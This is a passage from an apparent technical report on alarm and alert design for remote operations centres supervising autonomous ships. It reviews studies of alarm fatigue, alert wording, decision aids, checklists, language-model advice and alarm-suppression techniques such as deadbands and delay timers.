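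*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a study of 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments, provides further evidence of selective responding. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 100 more alarms an hour would delay confirmation of a high-severity alarm by less than one second, and of a low-severity alarm by about 21 seconds. Staff kept confirming urgent alarms quickly and let the others wait, as the rational-choice explanation would predict. But confirming an alarm takes less effort than going to a patient, so the Swedish times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia.

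The nurses' ability to predict which alarms matter may be the hardest part to reproduce in a remote operations centre. They knew each child's history and had been in the room earlier in the shift. An operator who hasn't looked at a ship for an hour knows much less about it when its alarm sounds.

### Why air traffic controllers did not stop responding

The clearest counter-evidence to the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied aircraft tracks around 495 such alerts from US centres that handle aircraft between airports. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

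Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, which suggests that false alerts had not made them distrust the system. They left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these included true ones. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common.

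Controllers' knowledge of the traffic explains the difference from the laboratory better than the share of false alerts does, since 44% of the alerts from Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid were false too. Controllers watch the same aircraft continuously, and they often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The alert was a backup to their own judgement, and they could quickly tell whether it was right, whereas the students had to leave one task and read a difficult gauge to find out.

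This explanation is supported by the finding that controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less when the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise. Controllers needed more help with these conflicts but were also less able to check the system.

Other explanations are possible. Keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main job, whereas the students had been told to give tracking and monitoring equal priority. The study also compared a handful of centres, which may have differed in traffic, staffing or training as well as in false alerts, so a modest cry-wolf effect could have gone undetected.

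In some air traffic control systems, most alerts are false or a nuisance. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US air traffic control centres were nuisance alerts. The estimate was based partly on how often controllers responded, so true alerts that they ignored could have inflated it. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African airspace as false, so controllers there had almost no experience of the system being right.

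A remote operator who closely watches one vessel is like the controllers. One who supervises several, and looks at each mainly when it raises an alert, is more like the students in the drone simulator. The 2009 result therefore offers little reassurance to a centre that uses discontinuous monitoring. It does suggest that, besides reducing false alarms, a centre could give operators enough information about each vessel beforehand to judge an alert quickly.

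### Alarm loads on crewed ships

Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects and certifies ships, has measured how many alarms crews receive. Its first study, Schliemann-Haug's *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2024), combined data from 15 ships with the views of 65 watchkeeping officers. Lloyd's Register reports that bridge alarms in open sea were about three times as frequent as nearly two decades earlier. On one bridge, alarms peaked at 74 an hour in a situation that required great concentration. Some types of ship averaged 2,500 machinery alarms a day.

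The follow-up, Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), drew on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) gives the main findings. Fewer than half of the ships stayed below the recommended 30 alarms an hour. Cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, presumably on average, since the peak was 4,691 in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second. The data covered over 2,000 days, which works out at roughly 20,000 events per ship per day, so "events" probably include entries such as acknowledgements as well as new alarms.

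Nobody can read eight alarms a second, so overload is enough to explain why an operator misses one at that rate. On ordinary days, distrust is a more likely cause. Crews thought fewer than 10% of alarms were worth acting on, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR: Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Reduced* (2026).

The alarms also made people physically tired. Many ships leave the engine room unattended for part of the day and send its alarms to an engineer who is off watch. On these ships, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. An engineer woken at night may respond more slowly the next day from lack of sleep, even if they still trust the alarms.

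To cope, some crews physically bypassed alarm circuits. Engineers told Lloyd's Register that it was common to silence alarms without acknowledging them, especially a chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly as a measurement hovers around its limit. On these systems, silencing an alarm also prevented it from sounding again if the condition became serious. Lloyd's Register says alarm fatigue contributed directly to at least three accidents, including the blackout of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*.

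In a pilot project on a cruise ship in service, the number of alarms fell by almost half over six months, without new technology or a major redesign. The work was ordinary marine engineering, such as correcting badly installed valves, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. Lloyd's Register also calculated that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could remove nearly 40% of the alarm load. It advises crews to repair the underlying fault before they remove an alarm or change its settings, because either change could hide a real problem.

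The published results cover one ship and count alarms without showing whether the crew responded better to those that remained. The reduction still shows that much of the load came from a few faults that engineers could fix. Fewer chattering and false alarms should reduce distrust, habituation and overload together, so the crew did not have to establish which of them was causing the problem.

All of these ships had crews. Staff in a remote operations centre can work in shifts and sleep away from the alarms, but one engine operator would receive the machinery alarms of three ships. Even if each ship stayed just under the limit of 30 an hour, that operator could get an alarm about every 40 seconds. An engineer on board can replace a chattering sensor during the voyage, but on an unmanned ship the sensor will keep triggering alarms until the ship reaches port, which would take at most five hours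 on the Kattegat crossing but could take weeks on an ocean voyage.

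## Wording an alert and advising on the action

The Philadelphia nurses could not tell what was wrong from the alarm messages on their phones, so a nurse had to go to the room to find out. Even a true and necessary alert can delay the response in this way. A remote operator who receives such an alert has to find the right ship, display and reading before they can start to think about a response.

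### What the message has to contain

A supervisor who was looking at another vehicle needs to learn from the alert which vehicle has the problem, what is wrong, what will happen if nobody acts, what to do, and by when. A rationalisation team already records most of this for every alarm it keeps, except the vehicle's name. The designer's job is largely to put that documented information on the screen.

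The blackout of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in March 2019 suggests how dangerous it can be for an alert to leave out the consequence of a fault. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructs the events from an interim accident report and other published accounts. Between five and nine in the morning, the ship's diesel generators raised 18 alarms for a low level of lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, more oil alarms sounded and generators shut themselves down to avoid damage. The ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board and came within about a ship's length of running aground. Porathe, writing before the final accident report, presumes that the engineers did not realise the alarms might lead to a sudden shutdown. His reading is provisional, but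 a message about an oil level contains no warning that the engine is about to stop.

Suppose ship B, one of the three Kattegat ships, raises a similar alert. A terse machinery message might be "DG2 LO SUMP LVL LO", which an engineer would read as a low oil level in the sump of diesel generator 2. The table shows how to improve this message one step at a time, using invented details.

| Step | Alert text |
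|---|---|
| Original | DG2 LO SUMP LVL LO |
| Name the vehicle | Ship B: DG2 LO SUMP LVL LO |
| Put the problem in words | Ship B: Oil level low in generator 2. |
| Add the consequence | Ship B: Oil level low in generator 2. Expect automatic shutdown and loss of propulsion. |
| Add the action | Ship B: Oil level low in generator 2. Expect automatic shutdown and loss of propulsion. Switch to generator 1 while clear of traffic. |
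| Add the deadline | Ship B: Oil level low in generator 2. Expect automatic shutdown and loss of propulsion at about 14:20. Switch to generator 1 before then, while clear of traffic. |

The alert names the vehicle first so that the operator can turn to the right display while still reading. The phrase "while clear of traffic" shows why this alert needs a person. The changeover might fail, so someone has to choose a moment when the ship can drift safely. A clock time is convenient when the deadline is several minutes away, but with only a minute or two left, a countdown is better because the operator doesn't have to work out the time remaining.

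Most of these steps also add a claim that could be wrong. The sensor measured only a low oil level. The shutdown time is a forecast, and the level may read low because the oil is sloshing in the sump as the ship rolls. The wording should be no firmer than the evidence. "Oil level low three times in ten minutes" reports what was measured, but "generator 2 is leaking oil" is a diagnosis that may send the operator after the wrong fault. If the forecast is rough, "shutdown possible within ten minutes" is better than "shutdown at 14:20".

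The finished message has 28 words, compared with five in the original. An engine operator who gets an alarm every 40 seconds can't spend ten of those seconds reading each message. One compromise is to put the vehicle, the problem and the deadline on the first line and show the rest when the operator selects the message.

### What the bridge standard requires

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), resolution MSC.302(87), covers the text of alerts on a conventional bridge. Under the standards, alarms, warnings and cautions should all have a message "of sufficient detail" for the crew to identify and address the condition. Messages should include aids for decision-making "as far as practicable", and speech is optional. The central alert display should make it easy to identify the function or sensor that raised the alert, and should offer an explanation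 or justification on request.

The standard doesn't limit the length of alert titles, fix their word order or list permitted abbreviations, so "DG2 LO SUMP LVL LO" might well comply on a ship whose crew can use it. It also doesn't define a decision aid or specify when one would be impracticable. The MASS Code goes somewhat further, stating that an alert should let the operator understand the consequences.

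IMO's distinction between alerts that text can explain and alerts that it can't is more useful to a designer. When there is a danger of collision or grounding, the crew needs information, usually graphical, at the workstation responsible for that function. For other alerts, the central display can hold everything the crew needs to make a decision. A remote centre could do the same. The generator alert might need only its 28 words, but a collision alert should bring up the radar and chart for that ship, because a traffic situation is hard to describe well in a sentence.

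Some of the standard suits a shore centre poorly. It doesn't require alerts to name the ship, since a bridge controls only one. Under the standard, if the link between the central alert system and a piece of equipment fails, the central display should warn of the lost link and remove that equipment's alerts from its active list until the link returns. This does little harm on a bridge, because the equipment still announces its own alerts. If the same rule applied to a shore centre's link with a ship, the operator would see a single warning about the link, and all the ship's other alerts would vanish from the list. It would be safer to keep the last known alerts on display and mark how old they are.

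### Fitting the message to what the operator already knows

A complete message wastes an operator's time if they already know part of it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people can work with alerts that leave out what they should be able to supply themselves. Their experiment was preregistered (they recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand) and used a game called DroneWorld. The 114 participants, recruited online, each watched four delivery drones on a grid of 24 numbers showing each drone's battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click on any that crossed a critical threshold. The grid had no colours or highlighting, so they had to read the numbers themselves or understand a spoken alert.

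Each participant played 20 scenes lasting about 17 seconds, with three or four problems in each. A briefing beforehand revealed most of the coming problems in ten scenes and only a few in the other ten. There were two versions of the voice assistant, and each participant heard only one:

- The **baseline assistant** announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. When too little time remained for another full alert, it beeped.
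- The **tailored assistant** used a model of what the listener knew to choose which problems to announce, when, and in how much detail. To someone briefed about drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low".

A full alert lasted 2.8 seconds on average and a shortened one 1.7 seconds, so neither assistant had time to announce everything.

| | Tailored assistant | Baseline assistant |
|---|---|---|
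| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on few of them | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on most of them | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Problems with neither a briefing nor an alert | 2.9% | 29.9% |
| Late-arising problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

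Overall, the tailored group's detection rate was 7.3 percentage points higher, and the group did not click more indiscriminately. Nearly all of the gain came from scenes with a sparse briefing. After a full briefing, the difference was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. Das and colleagues had instead predicted that people who knew more would benefit more.

Participants handled the shortened alerts well. They clicked a correct number first 93% of the time, compared with 29% for someone going only by the words, evidently because they also drew on the briefing and the display. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct number after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. With shortened alerts, they were about half a second faster measured from the start of the alert but 0.6 seconds slower measured from its end, which is roughly the time they needed to work out the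 missing part. They reported no more mental demand or frustration than the baseline group did.

The tailored assistant differed from the baseline in which problems it announced, when it announced them and how fully it described them. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, the result supports the whole policy and can't isolate the effect of the wording. The experiment therefore doesn't show that vague alerts work better.

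Their published schedules suggest that most of the gain came from the choice of which problems to announce. The gain was in the sparsely briefed scenes, and in seven of those ten the tailored assistant used no shortened alerts. In one of the seven, four problems arose together: drone 1's altitude, drone 2's battery, drone 2's distance and drone 4's wind speed. The briefing had covered only the battery. The baseline assistant announced the altitude and the battery and then beeped, so one of its two announcements repeated something the listener already knew. The tailored assistant announced the distance and the wind speed in full, and also beeped. In the fully briefed scenes, more than half of its alerts were shortened, and detection barely improved. But participants in those scenes already knew most of the problems, which left less room for any assistant to help, so the comparison isn't conclusive.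 Settling the question would take a third assistant that made the tailored assistant's choices but always used full wording.

The baseline was also a weak comparison. It worked through problems in order of arrival, without ranking them, whereas IMO's bridge display sorts alerts by priority first. Its messages were spoken, so they did not remain available like a written list on a screen.

After each scene, participants marked which numbers they thought had been critical. The tailored group was no more accurate overall, although it had detected more of the problems as they happened. Its members may have forgotten each problem after clicking on it, or may never have formed an overall picture. Either would matter in an operations centre, where an operator has to brief the next shift and may have to explain an incident. An operator who catches more problems may still be unable to do these things,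 so the centre also needs a written log.

Shortening alerts also depends on an accurate estimate of what the operator already knows. Das and colleagues controlled the briefings, so their assistant's estimate was accurate by design. A working system would have to infer this from what the operator had opened, acknowledged or looked at, and would sometimes be wrong. When a shortened alert could refer to two critical numbers, participants found both on only 70% of occasions. For a centre with three ships, it is safer to stop repeating what the operator has already dealt with but keep the ship's name in every alert, because an operator who guesses the wrong ship may steer it into danger.

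### Reporting a condition or commanding an action

The generator alert both reports a problem and recommends a response. The report and the recommendation affect the operator differently, particularly when the software is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two for aircraft icing in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. A status display showed pilots only where the ice was, while a command display told them how to respond.

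Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Nine had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in another eight and nowhere in the other four. The advice was right 70% of the time. Getting the ice's location wrong is dangerous because wing and tailplane stalls call for roughly opposite control movements. Pilots also find the location hard to check because they cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit.

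*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives the stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time with accurate information from the aid, and 89% of the time with inaccurate information.

These figures allow a rough calculation. If the aid is right a share *a* of the time, the overall stall rate is

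*a* × 18% + (1 − *a*) × 89%

At the 70% reliability in the experiment, this comes to about 39%, which is worse than the 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. That threshold wouldn't transfer to ships, where both kinds of error have different consequences. It also holds only if pilots would use a more reliable aid in the same way. They would probably trust it more, and its rarer mistakes might then do more damage. But the calculation shows how advice that is right more often than not can leave people worse off overall.

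Both displays helped when they were accurate and hurt when they were not. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when it came from the command display, and also when pilots did not know the icing conditions well. The command display probably did more harm because it spared pilots the step of working out a response. A pilot who has to get from "ice on the tailplane" to a response has a moment to notice that the aircraft doesn't feel that way, and the simulator reproduced the vibrations of each kind of icing. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as an imminent stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one.

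That exception covers few cases for remote operators. The ship usually has to respond without them if a danger leaves only seconds, and they have time to look at the evidence if it leaves several minutes. Commands make most sense in between, when operators have time to act but not to work out the situation, and even then only if the software is seldom wrong.

Showing how confident the software is might help people reject bad advice. An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, attribute misplaced trust partly to this lack of information, and studied a display that shows the aid's continually updated confidence in its own performance. But the confidence figure comes from the same software as the advice, so a ship that mistakes a fishing vessel for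 a cargo ship may report 98% confidence in the wrong identification.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) treats status and command as two points on a longer scale of assertiveness. A machine may display information, highlight some of it, recommend something, interrupt until the user acknowledges it, block further work, or take control. The paper advises designers to be conservative, because an assertive machine does more harm when it misleads. It also counts any technology that filters information or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive. By that standard, the label "cargo ship" already pushes the operator toward a conclusion, even without a recommendation.

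Another of Jalaeian and colleagues' rules is that a display must help people see when the automation is wrong about its surroundings, even if the automation can't detect the error. For the fishing vessel, that means putting the camera picture next to the label so the operator can see the nets. They derived their 14 rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. They say the rules still need testing in practice, so the icing experiment is better evidence for caution about assertive advice.

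### Checklists attached to alerts

A single line of advice isn't enough when the response takes several steps. On many modern airliners, the alerting system brings up an electronic checklist for the fault it reports. The system ticks off the steps its sensors can confirm, such as closing a valve, and the pilot ticks off the others.

For ship B, the checklist might run:

1. Compare the oil level with the oil pressure. If only the level is low, suspect the sensor and stop here.
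2. Check that the ship has room to drift if the changeover fails.
3. Start generator 1 and wait until it runs steadily.
4. Transfer the load, then stop generator 2.
5. Return the ship to automatic control and tell the technician.

The first step of a checklist matters most, because a checklist is a series of commands and every later step may be wrong if the diagnosis is wrong. Starting with a comparison of two readings gives the operator a chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before touching anything. Stanton's overheated pump would need a checklist that branches according to what the operator finds.

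The checklist format suits people who supervise several vehicles because an operator who leaves ship B at step 3 to deal with ship C can come back and see what remains. A checklist that stays open until the last step is complete also offers a remedy for the SAFEMASS hazard of forgetting to switch a ship back to automatic, because the missed step remains visible.

Checklists work less well when one fault raises several alerts. Each alert may open its own checklist, and two checklists may give conflicting instructions, such as to reduce the electrical load and to start another pump. The operator then has to decide which to follow first, a judgement the checklists were supposed to support. Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by grouping alerts that share a cause and writing one checklist for that cause.

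### Handing a ship over to an operator

An alert is often also a request to take over a decision. In the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the automation handed control to a crew who could not make sense of what they saw. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2021) uses the accident to argue that an autonomous ship must always have its own plan. It may request advice from a remote operator, but should carry on with its preferred response in the meantime. He proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display that opens when an alarm sounds. The display should give the operator an overview of the current situation, show the ship's interpretation of it and planned action, and provide simple controls for overriding that plan.

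A 2023 paper by Porathe sketches an alert screen for a situation in which another ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way. An orange border marks the alert as a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows the other ship as someone on the bridge would see it, and a short analysis names the collision rule that applies. Other parts of the screen show the weather, the recommended action and any alternatives. Shrinking pie charts count down to when the autonomous ship will carry out its own manoeuvre, a full turn to starboard. The operator can choose a different action with a click or, as a last resort, take manual control.

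The countdown shows what the ship will do if nobody replies, which the rewritten generator alert left out. In Porathe's example, if the engineers on *Viking Sky* had seen a coming shutdown with an option to defer it, they could have accepted some risk to the engines until the ship reached shelter. He also wants the ship to take its operator's readiness into account. Someone following a single ship may need only seconds to respond, while someone busy with another ship probably needs minutes, so the ship should send its request early enough for its operator to respond.

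One difficulty with the design is that alarm rationalisation makes a screen that calls for no action justified only if the operator might sensibly choose something other than the ship's plan. A countdown also favours that plan, since an operator who runs out of time accepts it by default. If the ship has misclassified the other vessel, the analysis, the recommendation and the default will all be based on that mistake. Porathe recognises that a wrong diagnosis fills the screen with irrelevant information and wastes time, and that no screen appears for a danger the ship hasn't noticed.

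He also proposes that the centre run a copy of the ship's decision software, fed with the same data, to cover brief losses of communication. When the link failed, the copy would keep predicting what the ship was doing, so the operator would have something to work from when contact returned. The prediction would soon go out of date, and the display would need to distinguish it clearly from live data.

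All of this is still a concept. Porathe's 2021 work was a desk study, without interviews or user trials because of the pandemic, and the 2023 paper collects design ideas and open questions. Neither measured whether operators understand a situation faster with the display or notice when its analysis is wrong.

### Advice written by language models

Engineers write ordinary alerts and checklists in advance and can't foresee every combination of faults. A language model can write advice for the situation at hand. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes such an assistant for a laboratory rig for research on compact nuclear reactors. Software turned raw sensor values into structured, plain-language descriptions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o used to analyse the state of the rig and advise the operator.

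In a validation case study, the model correctly reported readings, including a control rod position of 65.91% and an outlet temperature of 37.71 °C, and calculated safety margins. It also flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, to the operator. Such warnings would be valuable in a remote centre, where a faulty sensor can lead an operator to respond to a problem that doesn't exist.

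The researchers also claim that the plain-language interface reduces the operator's mental load, but their case study assessed the model's analysis and guidance and did not measure how people perform with it. Copying numbers accurately is also the easier part of the job. The icing pilots got into trouble because the aid gave the wrong location for the ice, and advice can cite every reading correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

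Engineers can review a fixed checklist before anyone relies on it, but newly generated advice reaches the operator unchecked, and the operator can't tell from its fluency whether it is right. A centre could avoid this by having a model draft alert texts and checklists in advance for engineers to correct, but these would not cover combinations that nobody foresaw. If the centre wants live advice, it could restrict the model to selecting from approved procedures and require the model to show the readings behind its choice.

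Researchers could model a test of such an assistant on the icing experiment. One group of operators would get the model's advice, a second would get a plain status display, and a third would get neither. The advice would be wrong in a known share of cases. Researchers would look first at how the advised group does when the advice is wrong, because a newer, more accurate model will give its operators less practice at catching its mistakes.

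## Suppressing alarms that do not matter at the moment

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several process units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later there was an explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces it to a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel that could not drain. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed out through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which could not handle it, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited roughly 110 metres from the flare drum. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

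For those five hours the staff faced what HSE calls "a barrage of alarms". HSE lists the excessive alarms among the failures because they made the operators' response less effective. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep running a unit that operators should have shut down, so fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion.

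The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and treats the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers two to ten alarms a minute hard to cope with during a major upset. Above ten a minute, it expects operators to abandon the alarm system.

Many of the alarms in a flood are true, and most may have passed a rationalisation review, because each would matter on an ordinary day. Suppression withholds them only while they don't matter. The Directorate distinguishes this from filtering an alarm out, which removes it from every display. A suppressed alarm leaves the main display, makes no sound and needs no acknowledgement, but it stays in the log and on the detailed displays. The Directorate recommends suppression rather than filtering because an irrelevant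 alarm may still be useful information about the state of the plant.

### Checking the signal

Before a system compares a measurement with an alarm limit, it should check whether the measurement is believable. This check, called signal validation, marks each raw reading as good or bad. It may use a range check (a tank can't be 130% full), a limit on how fast the value can change, or a comparison with a related reading. At Milford Haven, comparing the valve's indicated position with the flow through it might have exposed the fault.

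The Directorate wants operators warned about an unreliable signal that could affect their work. It also forbids later rules from using such a signal to suppress an alarm. Suppose a designer had suppressed a vessel's high-level alarm whenever its outlet valve showed as open, expecting the vessel to drain soon. If the valve was actually shut, the rule would have silenced the alarm while the vessel filled.

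Validation fails when a wrong reading looks plausible. A level sensor stuck at 60% passes both the range check and the rate-of-change check. Comparing it with a second sensor would usually reveal the fault, unless both are connected to the same blocked pipe and give the same wrong reading.

### Deadbands

Even a trustworthy signal can cause a chattering alarm if it hovers around its limit. A deadband reduces this by using one limit to raise the alarm and another to clear it. *OperAItor* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents built on large language models help run a chemical process with 22 alarms. In it, a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* starts when the measurement reaches *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*. A low alarm works the other way round. If ship B's low-oil alarm starts at 20% and clears at 25%, a level that swings between 19% and 22% produces a single alarm.

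Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, model an alarm with separate raising and clearing limits as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If *a* is the probability that a sample crosses the raising limit and *c* is the probability that it passes the clearing limit, then in the long run the alarm is active for a share *a* / (*a* + *c*) of the time, and new alarms start at a rate of *ac* / (*a* + *c*) per sample.

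A deadband greatly reduces alarms from a signal that hovers at its limit but does little about random spikes. When a signal hovers exactly at its limit and is sampled once a second, *a* and *c* are both 0.5 without a deadband, and 900 alarms start every hour. A deadband that reduces *c* to 0.02 lowers the number to about 69. A healthy signal that stays well clear of its limit, except for random spikes on 5% of samples, starts 171 alarms an hour without a deadband. With a deadband that lets half of the samples clear the alarm, it still starts 164, and the share of time in alarm rises from 5% to 9%.

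According to Adnan and colleagues' formula, a deadband increases the average alarm delay if an engineer makes room for it by moving the limit that raises the alarm further from normal operation, but not if that limit stays where it was. They nevertheless describe deadbands as delaying alarms.

The larger risk of a wide deadband is that it can hide a repeat of the problem after the alarm has started. Ship B's oil level could fall to 19%, recover to 24% and fall again without raising a new alarm, because the first never cleared. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes standards for exchanging plant data, defines a re-alarm time. An alarm that stays active for that long returns to the unacknowledged state, as if it had just occurred.

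### Delay timers

A delay timer deals with spikes by raising an alarm only after *n* consecutive samples have crossed the limit. A single sample back within the limit restarts the count. If a healthy signal crosses with probability *q* on each sample, the probability that all *n* samples in a given run cross is

*q*^*n*

With *q* = 0.05, the probability falls from 0.05 for one sample to 0.000125 for three. The price is a later alarm when the fault is real. If the fault pushes every sample across the limit, the alarm comes *n* − 1 samples late. If it pushes only a share *s* of them across, the average delay in samples, counted from the first faulty one, is

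(1 − *s*^*n*) / ((1 − *s*) × *s*^*n*) − 1

The table applies this to a signal sampled once a second.

| Crossings required (*n*) | Probability for a given run | False alarms per hour | Delay if every faulty sample crosses | Average delay if 80% cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 171 | 0 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 8.6 | 1 s | 1.8 s |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.43 | 2 s | 3.8 s |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.02 | 3 s | 6.2 s |

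Requiring three crossings instead of one cuts false alarms from about three a minute to about one every two hours, while delaying the alarm by a few seconds. Few other measures in alarm design have so small a drawback. But each extra sample adds a longer delay when a fault is weak and only sometimes crosses the limit, and a designer who tests the timer only with severe faults won't see this.

All these figures assume, as Adnan and colleagues state, that the noise is independent, meaning that one crossing doesn't make the next more likely. Noise in real signals often isn't independent. If a crossing makes the next sample 80% likely to cross as well, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, which is 256 times the figure in the table. On a rolling ship, for example, oil may slop away from the level sensor for four seconds at a time. A timer that requires three samples in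 a row, taken one second apart, would suppress none of the resulting alarms, but one set longer than a full roll would suppress nearly all of them.

Hospital data show a more modest benefit than the formula. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, describes a study that recorded 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients over 12 months. A two-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a five-second delay 49%. Elsewhere, a 14-second delay cut alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay by 67%. Much shorter delays would have removed alarms caused by independent noise, so many of these excursions evidently lasted several seconds. The percentages do not show how many of the removed alarms reported real but brief events.

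The acceptable delay depends on the alarm. At a closing speed of 15 knots, a ship covers about 150 metres in 20 seconds, which is little compared with an alert distance of 2.5 nautical miles. An engine that is losing oil pressure may be damaged in less than 20 seconds. Designers therefore set a separate timer for each alarm, and can add an off-delay, which keeps an alarm active until *m* consecutive samples are back within the limit.

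The same rule works on the output of predictive software. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a system that alerts only when the predicted probability of a bad outcome has stayed above a threshold for a set number of consecutive events. The paper tunes the threshold and the delay together, since both affect how many alerts get through. A ship's camera software could use this rule to ignore a wave that it briefly classifies as a boat. The delay would have to last longer than the wave, however, because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same wave, and three in a row are hardly better evidence than one.

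### Masks tied to operating state

Deadbands and timers do not suppress alarms for conditions that persist, even when someone caused those conditions on purpose. When an operator stops a pump, for example, the pressure downstream stays low, but nobody needs an alarm about it. A state mask checks the operating state of the equipment and suppresses the alarm in states where the condition is normal.

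The Directorate suggests masking alarms from equipment that is under test, out of order or down for maintenance. Its main example is an emergency shutdown, when the operator wants stopped pumps and low pressures but needs to know if a valve fails to close. Some alarms are useful only in a particular state. For example, once a shutdown is complete, the system could enable special alarms for unexpected behaviour in sections that should be isolated.

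Airliners suppress some alerts during certain phases of flight. The alerting system determines the phase from measurements such as airspeed, engine power and height. In the later part of the take-off run and the last part of the approach, it holds back most of the less serious alerts and shows them afterwards if the fault persists. During take-off, a message about a minor fault can be more dangerous than the fault itself, because it may prompt the crew to abandon the take-off at high speed and run out of runway.

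A remote operations centre could likewise hold back minor machinery alerts while an operator steers a ship through dense traffic. Take-off and landing last only minutes, but heavy traffic in the Kattegat could last an hour, long enough for a low oil level to cause a shutdown. Suppressing alerts at sea would therefore need a time limit, or an exemption for any alert that requires action before the traffic clears.

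A mask works properly only when the recorded state is correct. If a technician finishes work on a pump and forgets to clear the maintenance flag, the pump's alarms stay hidden while it is running. Deriving the state from measurements such as shaft speed avoids this, but then a faulty speed sensor can hide the alarms instead. Timing is also difficult when the state changes. Pressure needs a few seconds to build up after a pump starts, so lifting the mask at once triggers the alarm it was meant to prevent.

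### Alarms that follow from a known cause

One failure can trigger many true alarms in several states at once, with no planned change to explain them. If a power supply fails, for example, every pump on it stops. The rule for these cases uses a list of each alarm's known consequences. If alarm A is active and alarm B, which is on A's list, follows within a set time, the system withholds B.

During a shutdown, first-out processing shows the alarm that triggered the shutdown and suppresses the alarms that result from it. This depends on the order of events, so the Directorate asks for time stamps to the nearest 100 milliseconds or better for suppression logic, but only to the nearest second for the list that operators read. A remotely supervised ship should record these times on board, because messages may reach the shore in a different order.

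The Directorate exempts key alarms from suppression. These are the most important alarms, and they stay on view throughout an alarm flood. Loss of propulsion would be a key alarm even when a power failure causes it, because the operator has to act on it.

The rule can attribute an alarm to the wrong cause. Suppose a cooling pump's motor burns out ten seconds after the power fails. "Pump stopped" is on the list and within the time limit, so the system attributes the alarm to the power failure. The designer can catch this by having the system alert the operator if the pump doesn't restart when power returns. The system can also check for expected consequences that don't appear. If a generator trips and the signal that its circuit breaker has opened never arrives, the breaker may be stuck, and the system should alert the operator.

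### Grouping duplicates

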